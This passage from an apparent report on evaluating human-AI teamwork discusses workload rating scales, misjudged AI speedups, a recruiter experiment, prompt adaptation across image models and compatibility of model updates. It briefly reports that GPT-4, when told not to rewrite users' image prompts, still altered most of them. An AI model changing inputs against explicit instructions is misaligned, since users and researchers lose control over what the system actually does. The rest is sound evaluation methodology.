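In this study, testing with simulated partners that adapt gave results closer to those with people. PACE succeeded in 56% of games with these partners and 52% with people, while NestRL succeeded in 82% with these partners and 79.6% with people. The close match may be partly luck, since the study had only 25 participants and the two tests were not identical. But testing with fixed partners would have made PACE look far better than it was with people.

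Simulated partners can also adapt too much. The simulated followers were trained to work out their partner's goal and go along with it, which favors an agent that tends to lead. A person who has already decided to make tomato salad might just start chopping tomatoes instead of following the agent. NestRL's results with simulated partners and with people differed little, which suggests that few participants were so stubborn, though they may have been more flexible in a short game with a bonus than they would be at work. An evaluator could include some simulated partners that never give way and report results with them separately.

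A language model standing in for a user may not adapt the way a person would. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) had pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs describe the same 10 abstract shapes to each other over 50 turns. In the examples it gives, two language models' long geometric descriptions didn't get shorter. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a convention, such as a short name for a shape, and the model didn't adopt it. The experiment didn't test language models as substitutes for users, but a similar problem could arise there. A language model playing the office manager might write out full details every time, and the study then wouldn't reveal that the assistant ignores the shorthand a real manager would start using.

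Sarkar and colleagues decided not to build an artificial test group for Overcooked, because people adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to predict. That may be too strict for early development, when a developer has to compare dozens of versions and most of the differences are large. Zhang and colleagues' agent, for example, did best of those tested, both with imitation models and with people. But before relying on a simulated user, an evaluator should test it with a few agents that people have already used, including a weak one that they learned to work with. If the simulated user scores poorly with the weak agent from the first game to the last, while people improve with practice, it can help estimate a first-encounter score but not what trained staff would achieve.

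## Measuring the effort people spend on compensation

Someone who has learned to work with a weak agent may score as well as someone with a strong one. Neither the score nor a partner swap shows how hard that person is working to make up for the agent's faults. Evaluators need another way to measure that effort, and test pilots have had one for more than half a century.

In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, a report for NASA, Cooper and Harper (1969) explained that pilots can perform a given task about equally well in a wide range of aircraft, but have much less capacity left for other duties in the worse ones. Measuring how accurately pilots fly an aircraft is therefore not enough to evaluate how it handles.

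Harper and Cooper said in their 1984 lecture, *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, that compensating makes pilots more aware of the differences between aircraft, because they feel the change in workload. This is why Cooper and Harper had pilots do the rating.

### How the Cooper-Harper scale works

Before the flight, the evaluator defines a task and two standards of performance, desired and adequate. For a landing, these might specify how hard the aircraft may touch down and how far from the intended spot. After flying the task, the pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions:

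1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, it gets a 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, it gets a 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, it gets a 4, 5 or 6. If so, it gets a 1, 2 or 3.

The answers put the aircraft in one of four categories. The pilot then picks the rating whose description fits best.

| Rating | Aircraft | Demands on the pilot |
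|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Compensation is not a factor in desired performance |
| 2 | Good, negligible deficiencies | Same as for 1 |
| 3 | Fair, mildly unpleasant | Minimal compensation for desired performance |
| 4 | Minor but annoying deficiencies | Moderate compensation for desired performance |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable | Considerable compensation for adequate performance |
| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable | Extensive compensation for adequate performance |
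| 7 | Major deficiencies | Adequate performance is out of reach, but control is not in question |
| 8 | Major deficiencies | Considerable compensation just to keep control |
| 9 | Major deficiencies | Intense compensation just to keep control |
| 10 | Major deficiencies | The pilot will lose control during part of the task |

Cooper and Harper define compensation as the "additional pilot effort and attention required to maintain a given level of performance" when an aircraft has poor characteristics. The pilot's total workload is this compensation plus the work the task would take anyway.

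They considered describing performance and workload separately for every rating, but decided the descriptions would conflict because pilots can trade one for the other. For example, a pilot might concentrate hard and land very close to the mark, or land a little farther away while also keeping up with the radio. The aircraft is the same in both cases, so a rating based on accuracy or effort alone would partly reflect the pilot's choice.

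The scale is ordinal. A 6 is worse than a 5 and a 5 is worse than a 4, but the two steps may not be equally large, so averages can mislead. Cooper and Harper warned that engineers would be tempted to treat the ratings as ordinary numbers. The pilots' comments matter because they identify what needs fixing.

A rating also applies only to the task the pilot flew. Harper and Cooper give the example of a 0.15-second delay in an aircraft's pitch response. Pilots hardly notice the delay in aggressive maneuvers, but when they try to hold the nose on a chosen point, it makes the aircraft swing up and down. Cooper and Harper traced most large disagreements between pilots to experiments that had not clearly defined things such as the task.

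Raters need to understand the categories, and their skill affects how much effort a task takes. Cooper and Harper generally wanted pilots to judge an aircraft by their own skill and training, and evaluators to recruit pilots who represented the range of future users. Buyers may also reject an aircraft that raters find tolerable. One airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 or 6 for landing, which counts as tolerable, but later remarked that his airline wouldn't accept anything worse than 4½.

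### Questionnaires, second tasks, sensors and logs

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s, is a questionnaire that people usually fill in after a task. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, used it. People rate the mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration they experienced, and how well they think they did. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites a warning that adding these ratings together can hide what caused the workload. For instance, a high total could come from frustration with a slow interface or from the mental demand of a complicated task.

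The larger problem is that the questionnaire measures total workload, and an AI can reduce the work of the task while adding compensation. Suppose someone rates the effort of writing minutes at 60 out of 100 by hand and 45 with an assistant. The 45 could come from a good assistant that leaves 45 points of real work, or from a poor one that leaves 20 and adds 25 points of checking and repair.

A researcher can estimate how much of people's effort comes from the assistant's errors by correcting some of its drafts before people see them. If people report much less effort with the corrected drafts, the errors were causing much of the work. But people who don't know that a draft is clean will still check it, so this comparison measures the effort of fixing errors better than the effort of checking for them.

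A secondary task comes closer to measuring the spare capacity that Cooper and Harper had in mind. While people work with the assistant, they also do something simple, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If they respond to the tone more slowly with one assistant than with another, but do equally well on the main task, the first assistant probably takes more of their attention.

The second task adds to people's workload, however. In *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025), a study of cognitive training in virtual reality, people reported a significantly higher workload when they also had to do arithmetic. Cooper and Harper warned that extra tasks can interfere with a pilot's judgment of the aircraft, so it makes sense to collect ratings and secondary-task results in separate sessions. People using AI assistants also often have to wait for output. Someone who answers every tone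 while waiting may have no attention to spare while checking the draft, so the evaluator should analyze the waiting and checking periods separately.

Physiological signs don't require people to report anything. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, had 60 computer science students do two 20-minute programming tasks, one with the older model GPT-4o mini and one without AI. One brain-wave ratio, which tends to rise with mental load, was lower with AI in the first task but not in the second. People tend to blink less when they are concentrating on a screen, and students blinked more with AI in the second task but not in the first. Skin conductance and heart-rate variability, measured in 34 of the students, showed no significant difference.

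Even where the signs differed, using AI explained only a small part of the variation, and most came from differences between people. An evaluator would therefore have to compare the same person with and without AI. Any difference would also be hard to interpret. Burelli and colleagues took their results to suggest that students were less mentally engaged when they used AI. That could happen because the AI took over tedious work, or because students had stopped checking what it wrote.

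Logs and screen recordings show what people do and for how long. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labeled recordings of programmers at a resolution of about 10 seconds. When allowed to use AI, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

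These records can miss much of the mental work. The programmers also spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when AI was allowed, and a recording can't show whether someone who isn't typing is thinking hard or resting. Simple counts show even less, since a retry counts the same whether it follows a quick glance or five minutes of careful reading. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying an AI's suggestions. Counting accepted suggestions would miss all of that work.

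### When people misjudge what AI saves them

The Cooper-Harper scale relies on pilots to notice how hard they are working. People who work with AI can badly misjudge a related quantity, the time it saves them.

Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24% and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%.

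The developers were reasonable judges of time in general. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also reported the actual times themselves, task by task, and did so well enough to reveal a slowdown. Yet at the end they believed they had been faster. To estimate how much time AI had saved, they had to imagine how long the work would have taken without it, which is harder than rating an aircraft right after flying it, as a pilot does.

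Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt faster even though it was slower. They may have been right about the effort, so an evaluator should ask about effort and time separately. The evidence on whether the lower effort caused the slowdown was unclear.

That slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first study and by 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. An evaluator who times people working with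 several agents will have the same problem.

Self-reported speedups have meanwhile grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents' median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Current tools may produce large gains, but this survey can't confirm them.

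The same kind of error appears in short tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. Predictions for working without AI were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 94. People also overestimated how much effort AI would save. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. But one group made the predictions and another did the tasks, so the result shows that people expect AI to be faster than it is, not that they misremember how long their own work took.

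People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial in which developers doing a well-defined programming task estimated their productivity gain at about 35%, less than the actual speedup. In Burelli and colleagues' study, self-rated workload was related to performance differently with and without AI on only one of the six NASA-TLX items, physical demand. That is some reason to keep asking people about workload, although a study of 60 students could have missed modest differences.

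Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for measuring time or effort. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of surveyed engineers were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

Activity logs don't reliably measure this effort either. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes a study of 703 code repositories at a Norwegian public agency. Developers there felt more productive after they adopted AI tools, but activity in the repositories didn't rise significantly. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents reported higher productivity, and typing increased over time among both users and non-users of AI. Neither the amount of code nor the amount of typing measures how much useful work people did. The most reliable approach is to time comparable tasks with and without the AI, and to ask people about their effort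 immediately after each one.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The effort people put in also depends on how good they think the AI is. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a simple model of this, in which a person can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to work out the right one. Suppose the effort is worthwhile to the person only if it raises their chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI is right 75% of the time, working out the answer adds 25 points, so the person does it. If the AI is right 85% of the time, it adds only 15, so the person accepts the AI's answer. In this simplified version, the person with the weaker AI is always right and the person with the stronger AI is right 85% of the time, but the person with the stronger AI is still better off once the effort is counted.

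To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications were based on real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision.

The recruiters were randomly divided into four groups. One had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Recruiters with an AI knew its accuracy from the instructions. All recruiters reviewed four applications without AI and then eight more in their assigned condition, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they reviewed without feedback. They exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figures for the AI groups combine the average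 without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.

| Per application | No AI | Weaker AI (75%) | Stronger AI (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score that also counts confidence, 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
| Time | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s |
| Clicks to see more information | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, and followed the AI less often. Both differences were clear. The difference in clicks, which measured how much information recruiters looked up, was not statistically significant, so the extra effort showed up only in the time they spent.

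In this experiment, recruiters with the weaker AI and those with the stronger one made about the same share of correct decisions. Those with the weaker AI did better only on the score that included confidence, and that difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Accounts of the experiment often overstate the difference in accuracy. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, for example, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed those with the stronger one.

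The evidence that people learned the weaker AI's faults is also thin. Recruiters with this AI were about 3 percentage points more accurate than recruiters without AI in both halves of the main task, although Dell'Acqua writes that they learned to work with it and improved. The extra time they spent fell from about 12 seconds in the first half to 8 in the second, which could mean that they had learned where to look or that they were getting tired. Some learning may also have happened earlier, during the eight applications with feedback.

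In a 2024 blog post, Jason Collins pointed out that the stronger AI would have done better without the recruiters. It was right 85% of the time, while recruiters working with it were right about 74% of the time, so they must have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations. Even the recruiters whose AI was right more than 99% of the time made only about 85% correct decisions. These recruiters lost accuracy by intervening too much, which does not fit well with the idea that they had stopped paying attention.

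Jason Collins also noted that the instructions described the AIs differently in words as well as numbers. The stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". An evaluator could test whether the wording mattered by giving some people the stronger AI with the weaker one's description.

The team result is misleading as a comparison of the two AIs. The AIs differ by 10 points in accuracy, but the teams differ by one point, in favor of the weaker AI. Over 1,000 applications, the team with the weaker AI would take about 8.4 hours and the team with the stronger AI about 5.2. The extra three hours would produce almost no additional correct decisions. The stronger AI is the better choice, and the firm should also ask whether recruiters need to review every application.

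### Rating two writing assistants

The Cooper-Harper questions can be adapted to an AI assistant. The version below is illustrative, and nobody has validated it.

The task is to turn a recording of a one-hour meeting into minutes that are ready to send. In the desired result, every decision is correct, every task is assigned to the right person, and there are no other factual errors. An adequate result may contain up to two minor errors, such as a misspelled name. The evaluator sets the tolerable effort at 20 minutes of a person's time per meeting. Reading the minutes once takes five minutes, whichever assistant wrote them, which leaves up to 15 minutes for compensation.

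Within that limit, up to two minutes of compensation counts as minimal, up to five as moderate, up to 10 as considerable and up to 15 as extensive. The original scale doesn't cover cases where someone reaches the desired result only with considerable or extensive effort. This version rates those cases by effort, so the assistant gets a 5 or a 6.

The questions become:

1. Can the user prevent seriously wrong minutes from going out? If not, the assistant gets a 10.
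2. Can the user get an adequate result within 20 minutes? If not, it gets a 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the assistant good enough without improvement? If not, it gets a 4, 5 or 6, and otherwise a 1, 2 or 3.

The user can't see the errors she has missed, so someone else has to compare the finished minutes with the recording before she rates the assistant. Otherwise, a user who barely checks anything could give a poor assistant an excellent rating.

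Suppose five office workers use both assistants, in random order, after two weeks of practice with each. In separate sessions, a colleague sends them simple questions while they are checking the minutes, and the evaluator times their replies.

| Invented results per meeting | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished minutes | Desired standard | Desired standard |
| Reading them once | 5 min | 5 min |
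| Average compensation | 1 min | 13 min |
| Time to answer a colleague | 10 s | 50 s |
| The five ratings | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 |

A typical user of A answers yes to all three questions. She corrects a name or two and rates the effort a 3. A typical user of B can also keep serious errors out and finish within 20 minutes, but she has to split the recording, paste in the attendee list and replay several passages. She therefore wants the assistant improved and rates the effort a 6.

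B's 7 came from someone who needed 24 minutes per meeting. An average rating of 6 would hide that one user in five found the assistant unacceptable for this task, so the evaluator should report all five ratings along with the users' comments. The ratings also depend on the time limit. If the office could spare only 10 minutes per meeting, and B's users couldn't produce adequate meeting minutes in that time, they would all have to rate B at least 7, while A's ratings would stay the same.

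To validate such a scale, researchers would first have to check whether different users give the same assistant similar ratings. They could then give people more meetings than they can comfortably handle. If the scale measures compensation, the quality of the minutes should fall sooner with the worse-rated assistants, even if the minutes were equally good with every assistant in a quiet week.

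## What a change of model reveals

Suppose the company behind the office manager's AI assistant replaces its model overnight. The next morning she still pastes in the list of attendees, cuts long recordings in two and checks the names. The new model may no longer mix up names, but it may get deadlines wrong, which she has never needed to check. If the quality of her minutes changes that day, the likely cause is the new model and how well her old habits suit it, because she hasn't had time to adapt.

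A model update in effect swaps people's AI partner without the evaluator having to arrange it. But it usually reaches everyone at once, so nobody is left on the old model for comparison. Two procedures that an evaluator can run before the release help with this. A replay test takes inputs that people wrote for one model and runs them on another. A compatibility check takes the cases the old model got right and measures how many the new model also gets right.

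### How long habits last

People in the tracking experiments adjusted to some changed machines within seconds, but chatbot users' habits seem to last much longer. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed the opening messages of about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They separated what people asked for from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". Regular users kept bringing new tasks, but within about five conversations they settled on two to four ways of wording a request. These wordings differed from person to person, so users weren't all discovering the same best way to ask.

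Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found similar persistence among about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. As individuals gained experience, their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. Changes across the user population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. These measures are too coarse to detect a habit such as pasting in a list of attendees, but they show that an average over all users can change after a release just because different people have joined.

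A new model may loosen people's habits. Zhu and colleagues followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their first GPT-4 requests differed more in wording from their last GPT-3.5 requests than those last requests differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration, though people who changed their wording once and then stuck to it would produce the same result. These people had also chosen to try GPT-4, whereas many updates give users no choice. Zhu and colleagues note that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and abruptly withdrew GPT-4o, users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. The complaints don't show how many users had this problem, but they are what one would expect if people had fitted their habits to the old model.

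### Running old prompts on a new model

The most informative replay test used image generators that are now old. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2023 experiment in which people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and a bonus tripled the pay of the most successful fifth. The analysis covers the first ten attempts by each of 1,893 people.

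The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote every prompt. Nobody knew which version they had. A program measured how similar each image was to the target. Because the same prompt can produce different images, the researchers generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2 on a scale where identical images score 1, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and this gap widened from one attempt to the next. Both groups had the same number of attempts at the same set of pictures, so the difference in their prompts came from people adapting to the model they had rather than from practice at the task.

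To find out how much this mattered, the researchers ran the prompts from both groups on both models. They did this several months after the experiment, and they also reran each prompt on its original model, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average similarity for one combination. The total gain then splits into two parts:

Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

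The first bracket is the *model effect*, the gain from running the old prompts on the new model. The second is the *prompting effect*, the further gain from prompts that people wrote for the new model. The model effect was 0.0084 and the prompting effect was 0.0079. The two don't add up to exactly 0.0164 because Jahani and colleagues estimated them separately. They conclude that about half of the gain came from people adapting their prompts.

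That estimate is rough, because the 95% range for the prompting effect, calculated from the published p-value of 0.024, is about 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain. The experiment also didn't follow anyone through an upgrade. The old prompts came from people who had used DALL-E 2 for less than half an hour. Someone who switched models would have started adapting after seeing the first new image. The replay therefore shows what unchanged prompts achieve with a new model, but not how long people would keep using them.

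Automatic prompt rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or changed the wording in ways that made the image less like the target. The loss may be larger, because the researchers couldn't turn the rewriting off completely. According to the 2025 preprint by Jahani and colleagues, GPT-4 still altered 59% of the prompts in the group where it was told not to, although its changes were usually smaller. An evaluator should therefore ask whether any software alters people's inputs before the model receives them, since those changes may undo what people have learned.

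The share of the gain that comes from prompts also depends on the task. In the summer of 2025, the same researchers had 1,857 people design logos with the same three systems. There was no target to copy, so a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared pairs of logos and picked the one that better fitted the client's brief. This time about 93% of the gain came from the model and 7% from the prompts, and the prompting effect was not clearly different from zero. Yet the DALL-E 3 group's prompts were again about 25% longer. Someone reading only the logs would have seen the longer prompts but not whether they improved the logos. GPT-4.1 nano may have missed qualities that a client would notice, but the human raters the researchers tried often disagreed with one another.

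The evidence for current language models and coding agents is more limited. Several studies described below run fixed inputs on successive models, which measures the model effect. They don't collect new prompts from people who have learned to use the newer model, so they can't measure how much people would gain by adapting.

### Why "half" depends on the order of the calculation

Jahani and colleagues changed the model and then the prompts. They also ran the new prompts on the old model, so the calculation can also be done in the reverse order. The table shows the gain in similarity over the old prompts on the old model.

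| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020, which is not statistically significant. Changing the model then adds the other 0.0144, or 88% of the total. So the model's share is 51% in one order and 88% in the other, and the average of the two is about 70%. (The 88% and 70% are calculations from the published figures, not results that Jahani and colleagues report.)

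The two orders disagree because the new prompts and the new model help each other. One participant described a square "at a 35 degree angle". That detail is useful only if the generator can draw a square at the angle someone asks for. With a weaker generator, the extra words do little. The total gain has three parts:

0.0164 = 0.0084 (model alone) + 0.0020 (prompts alone) + 0.0060 (only with both)

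The last part is 37% of the total, and no calculation can show whether it is due to the model or to the people. All of it is credited to whichever is changed second, the model or the prompts, and averaging the two orders splits it equally. For the logos, the new prompts gained nothing on the old model and very little on the new one, so the model gets more than 90% of the credit in either order.

Which figure to use depends on the decision. A company that plans to upgrade while its staff keep their old prompts should expect the 0.0084. A company deciding whether better prompting could replace the upgrade should use the 0.0020. The 70% average fits neither decision, so an evaluator should report all four combinations rather than a single share.

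### Why conversations are hard to replay

The replay worked because the image generators had no memory of earlier prompts. Participants knew this, so their tenth prompt made sense without the first nine.

In a conversation, each message depends on the previous reply. Suppose the manager's second message to the old assistant was "Anna said that, not Anne." If the new model already credited the remark to Anna, the message corrects a mistake it didn't make, and the model may change something that was right. A replay can also make the new model look better than it is. If the manager supplied the agenda only because the old model asked for it, the new model will receive the agenda even if it would never have asked.

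One solution is to replay only the opening message. This keeps whatever people have learned to include at the start, such as the list of attendees, but leaves out their later corrections. Another is to give both models the same conversation up to some point and compare each model's next reply, though the new model then has to continue from replies it might not have written. To see how people respond to the new model's own mistakes, the evaluator has to randomly assign people to one model or the other and let them talk to it.

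Coding agents raise the same problem, and they also change the files they work on. An evaluator can restore a project to its earlier state, then give the new agent the original request and the instruction file that developers wrote for the old agent. Running the task again without that file would show whether its instructions still help.

### Counting the errors that are new

A more accurate model can make a team perform worse if it fails where users had learned to trust the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The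 doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the AI's predictions for those patients.

Their *compatibility score* measures how much of the old model's reliability survives an update:

C = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model got right)

For example, suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. An experienced user knows which 20 it gets wrong and solves those herself, so the team gets all 100 right. The new model is right on 88 cases, but on only 72 of the old 80, so its compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9. If the user keeps her habits, she accepts its answers on the old 80 cases, gets 72 of them right, and still solves the other 20 herself. The team's score falls from 100 to 92, although the AI's score has risen from 80 to 88.

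| Correct out of 100 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 88 |
| New user who accepts every answer | 80 | 88 |
| Established user with unchanged habits | 100 | 92 |
| Established user who has learned the new errors | – | 100 |

The new model also gets 16 of the user's 20 cases right, but she doesn't benefit because she still does them herself. For a user like her, who covered all of the old model's errors, the result after the update is

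team accuracy = 1 − a(1 − C)

where a is the old model's accuracy. Here that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. The new model's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula at all, so a developer who knows only that accuracy rose can't predict what will happen to established users on the first day.

Real users know a model's weak points less precisely than this, and someone who checks every answer would catch many of the new errors. Bansal and colleagues account for this with a narrower definition, which counts a new error only if it occurs in a case where the user trusts the AI. Evaluators can rarely observe which cases those are for each user, so the overall score is a practical substitute.

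Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also get the true answer by other means, but earned nothing if they did. Accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

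Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now erred only on some of the objects it had gotten wrong before, such as small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, Marvin was equally accurate but made a new kind of error, and they scored lower than they would have without the update. Each time a worker accepted one of these new errors, they earned 20 cents less than before the update, as much as five correct answers earned. Scores eventually leveled off again as workers learned the new pattern. But these workers found out after every object whether they had been right, so people in an office would probably take longer to recover.

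Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors. When Bansal and colleagues retrained simple classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, all six improved overall, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but raising it further reduced accuracy more. Developers shouldn't aim for compatibility alone, because a model that was right on exactly the same 80 cases as before would score a perfect 1 without having improved.

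### How to check compatibility when answers vary

The formula assumes that a model always gets a given case right or always gets it wrong, but a language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on every case and the evaluator treats a second run as an update, the compatibility score will be about 0.9, the same as in the example above, even though the model hasn't changed. The evaluator should first compare the old model with itself and then see how much lower the score is with the new one.

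Running each case many times shows which cases have really changed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol by running 900 benchmark questions 50 times on each. It also cites earlier measurements on models with downloadable weights, in which a single run per question missed 42% of the questions where reliability had changed.

How strictly answers are marked matters too. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor under strict marking, but the gap was smaller under looser marking. Evaluators should choose marking that suits the person or program using the output. The office manager can ignore a stray sentence above the minutes, but a program that files them automatically might fail because of it.

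*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied "negative flips", cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. As a share of the cases the old model got right, they equal 1 − C. None of the signals it tested predicted the flips for every update, so for now the evaluator has to run all the old cases on both models, not just those most likely to flip.

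### What recent updates have broken

One way people adapt to an assistant is by leaving things unsaid. If it always puts decisions at the top of the minutes, the manager has no reason to ask for this, and her requests won't show that she relies on it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) suggests that updates are especially likely to disrupt such habits. It ran unchanged prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old models, and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state as for those it did. For example, between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

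One precaution is to write down what users value in the old model's output, including things they never request, and check whether the new model still provides them. This is better than relying only on stating every requirement in advance, because the same models followed each instruction less reliably as they were given more.

The prompt also affects whether an update causes trouble. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Newer models got some judgments wrong that older ones had got right, even when their overall scores improved. In nearly all of the six model families, one of the prompts led to far more of these new errors than another. A compatibility score measured with a developer's own prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how an update will affect users who word their requests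 differently.

Some failures after an update happen because the application isn't reaching the new model, not because of the model's abilities or users' habits. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied how open-source applications coped when a provider shut down the model they used. In 14 of 180 migrations that people checked by hand, the application had failed without showing an error. Some programs turned the error into an apologetic chat message. Another, which identified breeds, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A user might spend days rewording her requests to a model that was no longer there. Before blaming the model or the users, an evaluator should confirm that the application is reaching the new model.

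### Measuring each release

An evaluator should measure new and established users separately. In the example with 100 cases, new users improved from 80 to 88 and established users fell from 100 to 92. If a test included equal numbers of both, the average would be 90 both before and after the update, and the evaluator would report no change.

Before the release, the evaluator should collect real inputs from established users, including their saved prompts and instruction files, and run them several times on both models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes such a routine at the software company Tursio. Staff run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then check that the company's current workload still runs correctly, and add to the test set if anything fails. The company's first migration took a couple of months, and this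 routine cut that to a couple of weeks. But the routine can repair only the prompts the company controls, not its users' habits.

To measure the effect on people, the evaluator can recruit both established users of the old model and people who have used neither model, then randomly assign half of each group to the old model and half to the new one. Comparing the two halves gives the change in the first-encounter score among new users, and shows what the update does to people who already have habits among established users. Established users should bring their own kind of work and their own saved prompts, because an unfamiliar laboratory task may not trigger those habits. They should also get the same notice of the update as the public will, since people who know about an update may check more carefully.

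| New users | Established users | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The new model is better and old habits do little harm | Look for habits that are no longer needed |
| Better | Worse | Habits that suited the old model now cause errors | Find the new errors and warn users about them |
| Worse | No change | Established users are making up for a weaker model | Time their checks and repairs |
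| Worse | Worse | The new model is weaker, or something is broken | Check the software, then consider delaying the release |

After the release, the evaluator should measure the same established users in the first few days and again a month later. If their results drop and then recover, the drop came from relearning, and the evaluator can estimate the total loss from the drop's size and duration. If their results stay low, users may not have noticed the new errors, or the new model may suit their work less well. Keeping a small group on the old model for that month, if the provider allows it, would help separate the effect of the update from other changes at work.

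People who start using the product after the release belong in a separate group. The evaluator should compare their first few tasks with those of people who joined before the release. Hicke and Tomlinson found that newcomers can differ from earlier users in what they ask for, so the comparison should use similar tasks.

Some established users will also keep habits that the update has made unnecessary, like the user in the example who still solves all 20 of her cases by hand. To find these, the evaluator could ask a few people to drop one habit at a time while a colleague checks the output.

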